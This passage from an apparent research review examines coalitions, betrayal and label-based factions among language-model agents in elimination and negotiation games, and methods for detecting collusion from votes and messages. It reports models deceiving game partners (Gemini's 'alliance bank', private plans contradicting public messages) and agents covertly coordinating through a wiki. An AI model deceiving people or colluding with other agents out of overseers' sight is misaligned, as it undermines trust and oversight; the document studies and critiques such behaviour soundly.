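Differences in what people and agents give up by keeping a promise may explain much of the difference. An agent with five possible targets loses little by sparing one of them, while someone who has promised to contribute to a common fund has to give something up. High rates of promise-keeping in the early rounds of an elimination game are therefore weak evidence that an agent will stay loyal when it has to vote out an ally to reach the final.

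### Betrayal in the Elimination Game

The "buddy betrayal" measure counts any vote against a private chat partner, so it can be misleading, as some of the messages lechmazur published show. Gemini 2.0 Flash told one partner, "Vote P6 or I vote you." If the partner refused and Gemini carried out the threat, the measure would record a betrayal, although Gemini had done what it said it would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet told another player that it had an alliance with P1 and that the player was "not part of it". A later vote against that player would also count as a betrayal.

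Some betrayals would appear even if agents voted at random. Suppose an agent has one private partner in each round. With eight players left, a random vote has a 1 in 7 chance of landing on that partner, and with three left, the chance is 1 in 2. If the measure also includes partners from earlier rounds, every vote by an agent that has talked to everyone would count as a betrayal. Models that last longer cast more votes in late rounds, so skilled players can look more treacherous than they are.

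The measure misses some broken promises. If P1 and P2 agree to vote against P3, but P1 votes against P4, P1 has broken the agreement without voting against P2. A better method would first identify the promises in the messages and then check them against the votes, as He and colleagues did.

The stored leaderboard covers 24 models from early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview came first, almost level with a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasoned before answering, and Gemini 2.0 Flash came last. Scores are multiples of one seventh, which fits a scale that gives 1 point for first place and 0 for eighth. On that scale, GPT-4.5 finished at about 3.7 on average and Gemini at about 5.4, where the midpoint is 4.5. Here too, the strongest models tended to outlast the others, but their advantage was modest.

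According to SourcePulse's *elimination_game*, lechmazur was still updating the project around the start of 2026, so newer rankings may exist. Agent Island is a better guide to newer models, though its results also predate the leading models of late 2026.

The old messages are still useful examples of reasoning about coalitions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet applied the reasoning from the derivation with Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee to a bloc of four, writing that "Someone must be fourth in that hierarchy." In another game, it warned a member of a trio that one of the three would become expendable once Claude was gone. DeepSeek R1 told an ally to keep P6's trust until the two of them were ready to turn on P6. At least some models in early 2025 could therefore think several votes ahead, both to break up other players' alliances and to plan their own.

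In other messages, agents lost track of the game. Several proposed voting against players who had already left, and one introduced itself by another player's label. Agents also complained that partners had revealed their private messages. A coalition can fail for reasons unrelated to incentives, and a researcher who assumes the players are competent will mistake some of these errors for strategy.

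### Three models against one person

Only language models played in the games described so far. In 2026 an independent developer tested models against one another and against people in So Long Sucker, a game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Each of its four players starts with chips of one color and lays them on piles that players can capture. A player who runs out of chips is eliminated unless someone else donates one. Players don't vote, but as in elimination voting, they need allies and only one can win.

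The developer's account, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, first describes 146 games among Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. A further 16 games, with Gemini in all four seats, bring the total to 162. The number of chips each player started with made a large difference:

| Starting chips | Games | GPT-OSS 120B | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 32B | Kimi K2 |
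|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43 | 67% | 9% | 19% | 5% |
| 5 | 20 | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% |
| 7 | 10 | 20% | 70% | 0% | 10% |

The developer concludes that Gemini's manipulation helps it in longer games. In its best-known trick, the "alliance bank", Gemini offered to hold another player's chips, promised to return them later, and then declared the bank closed. The developer also found 107 cases in which a model's private notes contradicted its public messages. In one, Gemini planned to eliminate Yellow with Blue's help while inviting Yellow to cooperate.

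There is little evidence that this trick won games. *SLS-Bench v1*, the developer's ranking of the models, shows that the 70% win rate comes from ten games. Seven wins in ten is better than the one in four expected by chance, but the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93%. The games in the table also add up to only 73 of the 146. The developer calls the ranking exploratory because the models did not all face the same opponents under the same conditions.

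When Gemini played against three copies of itself, it never mentioned an alliance bank, and the copies often talked about taking turns. The developer interprets this as cooperation between equals, and cites as evidence that each copy won about a quarter of the games. The change in their messages is better evidence of cooperation than the win rates, because four copies of one model should win about equally often however they behave, apart from any advantage of going first.

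#### The games with people

Between January 19 and February 19, 2026, members of the public completed 605 games online, each against three models. The models came from the original four plus Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. People won 535 games, or 88.4%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They were eliminated first in only 3.5% of games.

The models targeted one another more often than chance would predict. After capturing a pile, they targeted another model 86% of the time and the person 14%. Random targeting would have hit another model 67% of the time at the start of a game, when two of each model's three opponents were models, and less often later, because a model was nearly always the first to be eliminated.

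The models in So Long Sucker spent most of their attacks on one another, which counts against the idea that AI agents will automatically side with one another against a human. It also conflicts with coalition theory, because the human was by far the strongest player in most games, and three weaker players can often gain by combining against the strongest. In the Elimination Game, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 had described this kind of reasoning.

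The targeting figures do not show why. A player chooses from the chips in a captured pile, so people may have protected themselves by playing their chips elsewhere. The models may also have failed to notice who was ahead. Nearly 92% of their private notes mentioned the person's color, but the developer does not report telling them which color belonged to a person, and without knowing that, they could not have taken sides against the human.

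Some of the developer's other conclusions are weaker than they look:

- **Gemini's collapse.** Gemini 3 Flash won 70% of long games against models and 3.7% of games against people, which the developer treats as proof that its deception fails on humans. But if people win 88.4% of games, the three models share the other 11.6%, or about 3.9% each. Gemini's result is what an average model would get against people who are much better at the game.
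- **Mixed teams.** The developer reports that different models together are harder to beat than copies of one model. The strongest example is a team that held people to a 60% win rate, but it played only five games. The next hardest team was three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- **Quiet players.** People aimed 51.1% of their attacks at Kimi K2 and 3.9% at Qwen3 32B, and the developer concludes that avoiding attention is the best strategy. Kimi, however, held more than half of the models' seats, so people attacked it about as often as random targeting would predict.
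- **Phrases as evidence of deception.** The developer counted 1,245 "gaslighting" phrases in the games with people, of which 1,000 were "as promised". A player who had kept a promise could use the same words.

People who were losing may also have quit. Only 605 (17%) of the 3,505 people who played at least one turn finished. The developer argues that this did not affect the result, because just 0.7% of those who left partway had already been eliminated. But 98.1% of them left before anyone had been eliminated. Someone short of chips can tell they are losing well before the first elimination, so this check would miss most people who quit because they were losing.

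The published totals are also inconsistent. The 146 games among models and 605 with people add up to 751, but the developer gives a total of 698. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable, though the discrepancy could hardly reverse a result of 535 wins to 70.

For completed games, the evidence is therefore fairly strong that people usually beat these six models and that the models did not unite to stop them. It is much weaker evidence about models that know which player is human, share instructions, or have an operator who wants them to cooperate. The finding may not hold for newer models either, because all six are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. The six might have failed to unite simply because they played poorly, in which case better players would be more likely to combine against a person who was winning.

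## Shared labels and shared makers as grounds for alliance

In So Long Sucker, the models may not have known which of their opponents was a person. In other experiments, researchers tell agents exactly who shares a label with them, such as a model name or a color. Theories based on payoffs predict that agents won't form factions by label when nobody gains from favoring others with the same label, because a label changes neither the votes nor the payoffs.

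The theories of Baron and Ferejohn and of Acemoglu and colleagues leave open which of several equal partners an agent will choose. Agents could therefore choose by label without contradicting either theory, much as players on *The Weakest Link* often vote out the person with the worst quiz record in the first round. Stronger evidence against the theories would be agents splitting along labels even when this made a shared goal harder to reach.

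People favor their own group based on meaningless labels. The psychologist Henri Tajfel showed this in 1970 using "minimal groups." In the standard task, described in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), researchers randomly assign people to groups with names such as A and B. Each person then divides resources between two recipients, knowing only which group each recipient belongs to. People often favor the recipient from their own group.

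Labels also affect whose judgment people accept. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, compare an experiment on people by Abrams and colleagues with their own test of 12 open-weight language models. Each model saw seven peers give the same wrong answer to a question. The table shows how often people and models adopted the wrong answer:

| Source of the wrong answer | People | Language models |
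|---|---|---|
| Peers without group labels | 32% | 13.3% |
| Peers from the same group | 58% | 16.7% |
| Peers from another group | 8% | 7.6% |

The models moved in the same directions as people, but not as far. The models' figures are averages over three kinds of label. When the groups were labeled simply blue and green, a wrong answer from the other color swayed the models only 4.2% of the time.

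### The Exclusion game

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tests whether labels also shape votes to remove someone. In its Exclusion game, each agent contacts two others per round. Removing an agent takes two thirds of the votes, rounded down, so six votes among nine agents and eight among twelve. The group wins if it shrinks to the size of its smallest family within 20 rounds, or 30 rounds for the largest groups.

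The groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of open-weight models. The families were Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, NVIDIA's Nemotron, Alibaba's Qwen and, in the largest groups only, Z.ai's GLM. Agents from the same family were copies of one model. Some groups had the same number of agents from each family, such as 3/3/3, and others had unequal numbers, such as 4/3/2.

Only the labels beside the agents' numbers changed between conditions:

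- **No labels.** Agents saw only one another's numbers.
- **True labels.** Agents saw their own family and everyone else's.
- **Shuffled labels.** Every agent had the name of a family it did not belong to, and the others saw that false name too.
- **Colors.** Words such as "teal" and "coral" replaced the family names, in both a true and a shuffled version.

The researchers ran each setting 50 times. They did the same with Leader Election, in which three quarters of the agents have to agree on a representative.

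### How the agreement graph works

The researchers looked for factions by recording which agents followed one another's votes. Suppose Kim and Lee are labeled Qwen, and Mia and Ned are labeled Gemma. In each of six rounds, every agent writes to the agent that shares its label and to one of the other two, alternating between them.

1. **Count the contacts.** Kim writes to Lee six times, and to Mia and Ned three times each.
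2. **Check the next vote.** Each message comes with the sender's vote. If Kim votes against Mia and contacts Lee, and Lee votes against Mia in the next round, that is a match. Suppose Lee matches Kim four times out of six, while Mia and Ned each match Kim once out of three.
3. **Draw weighted arrows.** The arrow from Kim to Lee has a weight of 4/6, or 0.67. Those from Kim to Mia and Ned have a weight of 1/3, or 0.33.
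4. **Compare the averages.** If the other three agents follow the same pattern, arrows between label-mates have twice the average weight of the rest. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference.
5. **Find communities.** This step adds up the matches in both directions, giving eight for Kim and Lee, eight for Mia and Ned, and two for every other pair. An algorithm called Louvain then looks for groups whose members are more strongly linked than their overall number of matches would predict. Here it finds Kim and Lee in one group and Mia and Ned in the other.
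6. **Score the overlap with the labels.** The score, called adjusted mutual information, is 1 when the communities and labels coincide and about 0 when they overlap no more than chance would predict. In this example it is 1.

With shuffled labels, the researchers could score the same communities twice, once against the labels and once against the true families. If Kim and Mia were really copies of one model and Lee and Ned copies of another, the scores would be 1 and −0.5, respectively.

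The researchers reported a faction only if all four tests, two of the ratio and two of the overlap score, passed after correction for multiple testing. Both measures depend partly on whom agents write to, as well as whom they follow. More messages give more chances for a match in step 5, and a pair that never made contact counts as zero in step 4. A reported faction may therefore partly reflect a habit of writing to agents with the same label.

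### Factions wherever labels appeared

All 24 experiments with true or shuffled family labels produced factions, and none of the 12 without labels did. The ranges below cover the different group sizes and the equal and unequal families:

| Labels shown | Compared with | Overlap in Exclusion | Overlap in Leader Election |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True families | True families | 0.55–0.76 | 0.24–0.53 |
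| Shuffled families | Labels shown | 0.55–0.69 | 0.18–0.35 |
| Shuffled families | True families | 0.03–0.29 | 0.04–0.18 |
| Shuffled colors | Colors shown | 0.72–0.95 | 0.18–0.31 |

The agents followed the labels they saw, even when the labels were false. Under shuffled labels, the true families passed the tests only in groups of nine with families of unequal size. In a group split 4/3/2, giving every agent a false label forces all members of one family to share a label, so grouping by label partly coincides with grouping by true family.

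Reputation can't be the main cause, because the agents also divided by color, and colors have no reputation. In Exclusion, the factions matched shuffled colors even more closely than they matched shuffled family names. The pattern also held when the researchers removed Gemma from the groups or gave all the models the same sampling settings.

The labels affected what the agents wrote. No message named a model family when agents had no labels, but 32% to 39% of the messages in Exclusion did when the labels were true. In one game with shuffled labels, a GPT-OSS agent told it was a Gemma proposed removing an agent labeled GPT to reduce the GPT side from three to two. In a Leader Election game, a Qwen agent labeled GPT wrote that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence."

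The researchers describe both games as having no stakes, because the group wins or fails together and nobody earns anything for helping their own family. This is less clear in Exclusion, where the prompt defines winning as having few enough agents remain but doesn't specify whether removed agents win too. An agent that wanted to survive would also notice that the target size equals the size of the smallest family, so one whole family could survive. This may help explain why the factions were stronger in Exclusion, but it can't explain the factions in Leader Election, where nobody leaves.

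### What the factions cost

The labels made both games harder to win:

| Game | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true labels | Average rounds | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 12.0 to 13.9 | +37% |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 17.3 to 18.8 | +35% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 29.9 to 30.0 | +14% |
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 to 9.8 | +76% |
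| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 to 10.5 | +82% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 to 10.9 | +86% |

Tokens are the pieces of text a model produces, including its reasoning. The average success rate fell from 96% to 81%, leaving out the largest Exclusion groups, which almost always failed. Failed games count as lasting until the round limit, so the Exclusion figures understate the delay.

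The removal threshold may explain how factions cause failure. With three families of three, any two families have the six votes needed to start removing the third, and they can continue until it is gone. Removing one of the remaining six agents takes four votes, but each family has only three. Unless someone votes against a label-mate, the group is stuck at six and loses. The group can avoid this by changing alliances so that all three families shrink together, but agents loyal to one partner family would not do that.

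The labeled groups finished later and failed more often. If labels had only helped agents agree on a target, these groups should have finished sooner, so payoffs alone do not explain the factions.

Labels also made groups less accurate in a third task, where each group elected a leader whose answer to a graduate-level science question became the group's answer. True labels lowered the share of correct group answers from 82% to 75% with nine agents, and from 72% to 64% with twelve. In one game, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for a Qwen agent with the wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable." It wrote only to two other Qwen agents and adopted their answer in the next round. The group elected its candidate and got the question wrong.

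Soffer and colleagues found that telling models to reason before answering removed most of the effect of group labels. With reasoning, models adopted a wrong answer from their own group 8.1% of the time and from another group 5.6% of the time, neither clearly different from the 6.7% without labels. The agents in Exclusion often wrote thousands of characters of reasoning and still split into factions. The results may differ because reasoning can find a correct answer but can't determine which of nine similar agents should leave.

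### Jury votes for a shared maker

Players in Agent Island have random labels that do not show which company made each model. Murphy still found that jurors were more likely to vote for a finalist made by the same company as they were.

The analysis covers games in which the two finalists came from different providers. Each jury vote produces two observations, one for each finalist. If an OpenAI juror votes for an OpenAI finalist over a Google one, the first observation records a vote for a finalist from the same provider, and the second records no vote for a finalist from a different one. Murphy fitted this equation to 3,601 such observations, from about 1,800 votes:

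*vote* = α (for the finalist's provider) + β × *same provider* + error

*Vote* and *same provider* are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each provider has its own α, which captures how popular its finalists are with jurors from other providers. The model needs this term because OpenAI's finalists do well with every jury. β then measures how much more likely a juror is to support a finalist from its own provider. The uncertainty estimates allow for correlation between votes from the same game.

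The estimate of β was 8.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 11.8. Murphy also estimated it separately for the larger providers:

| Finalist's provider | Extra support from jurors of the same provider | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +15.7 points | below 0.001 |
| Google | +10.4 points | 0.127 |
| xAI | +7.5 points | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | +3.7 points | 0.178 |

Only the OpenAI estimate is clearly different from zero. The estimates for Google and xAI are so uncertain that they are consistent with either no preference or one as large as OpenAI's.

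An effect of this size would seldom decide a game. Suppose four jurors are each equally likely to choose either finalist, and the fifth has a 58.3% chance of choosing one of them, 8.3 points above even. The fifth vote matters only when the others split two against two, which happens 37.5% of the time, so the favored finalist's chance of winning rises by about three points.

Part of the effect may come from which models reach the final. An OpenAI model can face an OpenAI juror only if it outlasted another OpenAI model, so it is likely to be one of the company's stronger models. Jurors from every company might prefer it for that reason. The equation controls for the finalist's provider but not for the particular model, so some of that extra support would be measured as loyalty. The bias should be largest for OpenAI, whose models have estimated skills from 0.15 to 5.64, while Anthropic's range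 from 0.59 to 2.07. Comparing jurors within the same game would avoid this problem, because they all choose between the same two finalists.

### Why a preference might appear without names

If the jury preference is real, it seems to conflict with the Exclusion results. Copies of the same model formed no factions when their labels were hidden, but different models from the same company favored one another in Agent Island.

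#### Recognizing a style

Agents might recognize other agents from their own model family by the way they write. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* checks this in groups of twelve agents by calculating how probable each agent's messages were according to the other agents' models. Models assigned slightly higher probability to messages from their own family, whatever labels the agents saw, so the text carried some information about which family wrote it.

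The votes did not follow those traces. The researchers also measured the probability an agent gave to copying another agent's vote. Agents favored votes from their own family very little without labels, and favored votes from agents with the same label more once labels were shown. When the labels were shuffled, they favored votes from agents with the same false label.

The traces may add up to strong evidence over a whole message. The gap was at most 0.07 nats (units of log-probability) per character. Over a 200-character message, that could add up to 14 nats, or a factor of about a million in probability. The agents may have had usable evidence of who was related to them and not used it.

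Models are also bad at naming the author of a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written each of 2,000 passages. They were right 10.9% of the time for short passages and 10.3% for longer ones, while guessing would give 10%. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the passages. The models in Exclusion named their own family correctly in only 35% of answers when they had no label, and when given a false label they repeated it in 78%. Deliberate recognition therefore probably doesn't explain the jury votes, though newer models may be better at it.

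#### Sharing a taste

A juror can prefer a speech by a model from its own company without recognizing the source. Models from one company may have learned from similar data and feedback, and so may favor the same kinds of argument. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with models from four open-weight families. The models judged pairs of answers to general prompts and never saw their own. The researchers compared how much support each family's answers received from a judge in the same family and from other judges, so a family would not look biased just because it wrote better answers.

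Judges gave answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4), close to Murphy's 8.3 points. The effect was positive in all four families, and controlling for human ratings of the answers did not reduce it.

Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because its wording is familiar. The judges' models gave such text a log probability 0.69 nats per token higher. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this, the statistical effect of family shrank by 61%. They caution that this does not prove familiarity caused the preference, because judges might both expect and value the same good qualities in a text.

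Shared taste could explain the different results without names. A jury in Agent Island compares two long speeches, much as the judges compared two answers. An agent in Exclusion chooses whom to remove based on a few short messages about votes, which contain little for it to like or dislike. The tests for factions could also miss a slight lean toward an agent's own family. In the unlabeled Leader Election games with twelve agents in equal families, the ratio of agreement within families to agreement between them was 1.16. It fell to 0.99 when all the models had the same sampling settings, so even this small lean may have come from the settings rather than kinship.

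The evidence on particular companies is less consistent. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families after controlling for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude jurors in Agent Island showed no clear preference for Claude finalists. The two results involve different model generations and tasks, so they don't necessarily conflict.

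Unlike judges that rate separate answers, jurors also remember the game. If models from the same company tend to make pacts with each other, a juror that favors a model from its own company may be rewarding a past ally rather than responding to their shared origin. Giving the final speeches to new copies of the jurors' models, with no memory of the game, would distinguish these explanations. The copies should still show the preference if it comes from taste, but not if it comes from past alliances.

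#### Different models and different stakes

The models in Exclusion were fairly small, while Agent Island includes the leading commercial models of early 2026. Newer models may react to labels quite differently. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) ran a version of the minimal-group task with fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other.

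In the version where the agent dividing the points could keep none, twelve of the OpenAI models favored their own group by more than three points based on the label alone, with a median of about six. The median fell to about two when agents could keep points for themselves. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism in either version.

What agents had seen others do mattered more once giving had a cost. Chen gave each agent an invented ten-round history and measured how many more points it then gave to its own group:

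| Model | Each group had favored itself | Everyone had split equally | The agent's group had favored the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +8.2 | +1.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

GPT-6 Astra treated both groups equally in live games because it began with equal splits and then saw only equal splits. It might well favor its own group if it played among agents that favor theirs. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward the other group but hardly copied favoritism toward its own.

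An individual's past behavior could also outweigh its group label. Chen gave agents a history in which groups generally favored their own members, but the member of the agent's own group had treated it stingily and the outsider had treated it generously. With the labels hidden, eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favored their own group. Showing the labels moved some mid-sized models back toward their own group. In an elimination game, a stronger agent may therefore favor an agent that has kept a pact with it over one from the same maker.

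Voters in Exclusion and on the Agent Island jury lose nothing by favoring their own kind. Jurors are already out of the game and gain nothing from either result. But in an elimination vote, an agent that spares a player with the same label may later be eliminated by that player. Chen's results suggest that if Agent Island displayed its players' makers, the names would affect the jury's votes more than they would affect the earlier votes. Among the newest models, the names might affect neither until some agents had visibly voted along company lines.

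## Finding coalitions in votes and messages

An observer who suspects a coalition often has only the agents' messages and votes to go on. Agents who never made a pact can still choose the same target, so a majority vote does not prove that a coalition exists. The observer first has to work out how often the votes would match without a coalition.

### How often random votes match

Suppose five players vote at random, each choosing one of the other four.

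1. Any one player can receive votes from four others, each with a chance of 1/4. The chance of exactly three votes is 4 × (1/4)³ × (3/4), or 12/256, and the chance of all four is 1/256.
2. That player therefore has a 13/256 chance of receiving three or more votes.
3. With only five votes, two players can't both receive three, so the chances for the five players add up to 65/256, or about 25%.

If players voted at random, about a quarter of five-player rounds would still appear to have a majority coalition. Each Agent Island game has one five-player round, so random voting would produce about 254 false majorities across the 999 public games.

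The result is very different if the observer names the suspects before the vote. Suppose the suspects are Ann, Ben and Cal, and the other two players are Eve and Fay. By chance, all three suspects choose Eve 1 time in 64 and Fay equally often, so they agree on an outsider 1 time in 32. If they remove Eve, each suspect has three possible targets in the next round, and all three choose Fay 1 time in 27. They therefore agree on an outsider in both rounds only 1 time in 864.

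An observer who looks for a matching trio only after both votes has ten to choose from. One of the ten would match by chance in 1 game in 86, producing about 12 false discoveries in 999 games. Observers should therefore name suspects before examining the vote. An observer who first notices a trio in the five-player round can still test it in the next round, but only the second match counts as evidence, and it would happen by chance 1 time in 27.

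In the recorded game, XTFR and PXBB chose the same target in four consecutive rounds, starting with six players. If everyone voted randomly, a pair named in advance would do this 1 time in 600. But six players form fifteen pairs, so the chance that some pair does it could be as high as 1 in 40. Murphy also chose this game from a large collection as an illustration, which further weakens the streak as evidence of a coalition.

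In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) describes making a similar mistake with real data. In mid-2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board to share answers to their research tasks. Murtuza tested whether different agents edited the same page close together in time more often than chance would predict, by comparing the real log with copies in which the agents' names had been shuffled. The test found strong evidence of coordination (p = 0.0005).

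The result was an error because Murtuza's code had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents. Shuffling the names could only lower that number, so the real log was certain to look exceptional. Murtuza then rebuilt the list without using the agents' names and left out a few general pages that almost everyone edited. Of the 27,162 pairs on the new list, 88.6% came from different agents, a lower share than in the shuffled logs. Agents mostly made several edits in a row to their own pages.

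Murtuza found relay messages in 4,320 of the wiki's 13,692 page revisions, so the agents were still coordinating. The timing test missed this because it measured something other than coordination. A test on votes can miss a pact in the same way, so a negative result doesn't show that the agents had none.

### Why agents agree without a pact

Even a correct calculation of how often votes would match by chance sets too low a standard for identifying a coalition, because agents don't vote at random. They all hear the same speeches, and in the elimination games of He and colleagues, 65% of the other players' votes followed a public call to remove someone. If three agents each independently followed such a call at that rate, all three would vote for the target 27% of the time. If they voted at random in a five-player game, this would happen less than 2% of the time.

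Agents may also judge the speeches alike because they learned from similar material. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how hundreds of models answered multiple-choice questions. They counted only questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly, since two good models will often agree on the right answer.

| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected by chance |
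|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. The strongest agents in a game may therefore be the most likely to pick the same target independently. Models also make similar errors in open-ended judgments. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though some of the correlation may come from answers that had leaked into the training data.

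Copies of a single model can match in much odder details. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a video game at the same time, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do, the agents all defected at once. An observer could easily mistake that for a plan. Matching phrases are weak evidence of a bloc for the same reason, although Murphy's player FDDZ treated them as a sign of one.

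### Comparisons that keep the speeches

A better comparison keeps what the agents have in common and removes only the suspected pact. An observer who has only a log can keep each round's votes and shuffle which agents cast them. A target that everyone found obvious then gets as many votes in the shuffled logs as in the real one.

In round 3 of the recorded game, QSZX received three votes, and XTFR and ZJLW received one each. Since nobody can vote against themselves, the five players could have cast these votes in six ways. In two of the six, XTFR, PXBB and ZJLW all vote against QSZX. Random voting would produce the trio's agreement 1 time in 32, but the chance is 1 in 3 once the observer allows for QSZX's unpopularity.

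XTFR and PXBB's streak of matching votes is also weaker evidence of a coalition than it seems. All the votes are known for only two of its four rounds. When those votes are shuffled among the voters, the pair matches in both rounds 1 time in 6, compared with 3 times in 100 under random voting. The last vote adds no evidence, because with three players left, two votes against one player must come from the other two.

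One game therefore provides little evidence under this test, so an observer would need to combine many games. Player labels in Agent Island change from game to game, so the observer would have to track particular models, such as two from the same company. The test can also miss a real coalition if, for example, three allies persuade everyone else to vote with them. Their target is then popular in every shuffled log too, so their agreement doesn't stand out.

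Researchers who run the games themselves can change what the agents see, as *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* did by shuffling labels. To test for a pact, they can instead replay the same round without private talk.

He et al. replayed four of their games from the same starting positions without discussion. The clearest effect was in Dead Last, where the three finalists share 100 points only if they all propose the same split. They all proposed the same split in 40% of finals with discussion and 2% without it.

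Models also use their speeches to reason before they vote, so removing discussion takes away this chance to reason. To separate the two effects, He and colleagues ran a third version of Werewolves in which each player wrote its thoughts in private instead of speaking. The werewolves won 56% of games with discussion, 73% without it and 69% with private reasoning. The villagers had therefore benefited mainly from what others told them. Neither elimination game had this third version, so part of the drop in agreement in those games may have come from lost reasoning.

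In Agent Island, a researcher could restart round 3 many times from the same point and replace the private talks with a private reasoning turn in half of the runs. Those runs would also need the earlier promises deleted from the agents' memories, because XTFR and ZJLW made their pact in round 1. If the trio still chose QSZX about as often as in the other runs, its pacts would not explain the vote. A single replay would not be enough to tell, because luck has a large effect on these games.

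*Colosseum* (2026) adds a secret channel to a cooperative task to test whether agents use it to collude without being told to. It also includes agents told to put their own group first, as a known case of collusion for comparison.

A researcher could also replace PXBB with a fresh copy of the same model that receives the public record of the game but none of PXBB's private messages. If the copy also votes against QSZX, the speeches are enough to explain the vote. If it doesn't, PXBB's private promises are the more likely cause. Using the same model matters because a different one might vote differently for reasons unrelated to the pact.

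A substitute from another company would not be an independent judge either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. The same formula gives the chance that two agents both vote for a particular player:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are each agent's chance of choosing that player, and *ρ* is the correlation between their choices. If both chances are 1/4 and the choices are uncorrelated, both agents choose the player 6% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal states and found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them. If votes had the same correlations, two agents from one family would both choose the player 13% of the time, and two from different families 11%,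 so mixing families would barely reduce accidental matches.

### Turning a theory into a forecast

These comparisons test whether a particular group coordinated. A theory of coalitions should also predict how agents will vote in games not used to develop it. Before the vote, the forecaster estimates the probability that each voter will choose each possible target. For each voter, the Brier score sums the squared differences between these probabilities and the outcomes, which are 1 for the actual target and 0 for the others.

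Lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for a forecaster who is certain and right to 2 for one who is certain and wrong. Spreading the probability evenly over four targets always scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe.

The recorded game provides an example. In round 2, ZJLW, QSZX and FDDZ had voted together against HQKM, while XTFR and PXBB had voted against QSZX. Once HQKM had left, the group of three was a majority of the five remaining players. A simple coalition theory would predict that the three would now remove XTFR or PXBB. Suppose the forecaster expresses this as follows:

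- ZJLW, QSZX and FDDZ each have a 40% chance of voting for XTFR, 40% for PXBB and 10% for each of the other two players.
- XTFR and PXBB each have a 70% chance of voting for QSZX again and 10% for each of the others.

A much simpler rule is that agents repeat their last vote. It predicts with certainty that XTFR and PXBB will choose QSZX, and it guesses evenly for the other three, because their last target has left the game. The table shows each method's score for the round:

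| Voter | Actual vote | Even guess | Repeat the last vote | Coalition theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTFR | QSZX | 0.75 | 0 | 0.12 |
| PXBB | QSZX | 0.75 | 0 | 0.12 |
| ZJLW | QSZX | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| QSZX | XTFR | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| FDDZ | ZJLW | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The coalition theory predicts this round better than the even guess but worse than the simple rule, mainly because ZJLW changed sides and FDDZ voted against ZJLW. The probabilities are invented and one round is too little evidence to rank the methods, but a researcher who compared the theory only with the even guess would have counted this round as a success.

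The simple rule was also lucky, since it would have scored 2 for any voter who changed targets. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents on forecasting world events, shows the same penalty. In its version of the score, higher is better and making no forecast scores 0. A forecast that gave the eventual Super Bowl winner 15% and another team 55% scored below zero.

*Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026), a study on a different subject, shows how to run such a test fairly. The researchers predicted which brands language models would name and fixed their forecasts in advance. The main forecast had to beat three simple rules (a constant, the overall rate and each brand's own history) on both the Brier score and the log loss, which depends only on the probability given to what happened. When they calculated the uncertainty, they grouped related questions because answers to similar questions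 are not independent.

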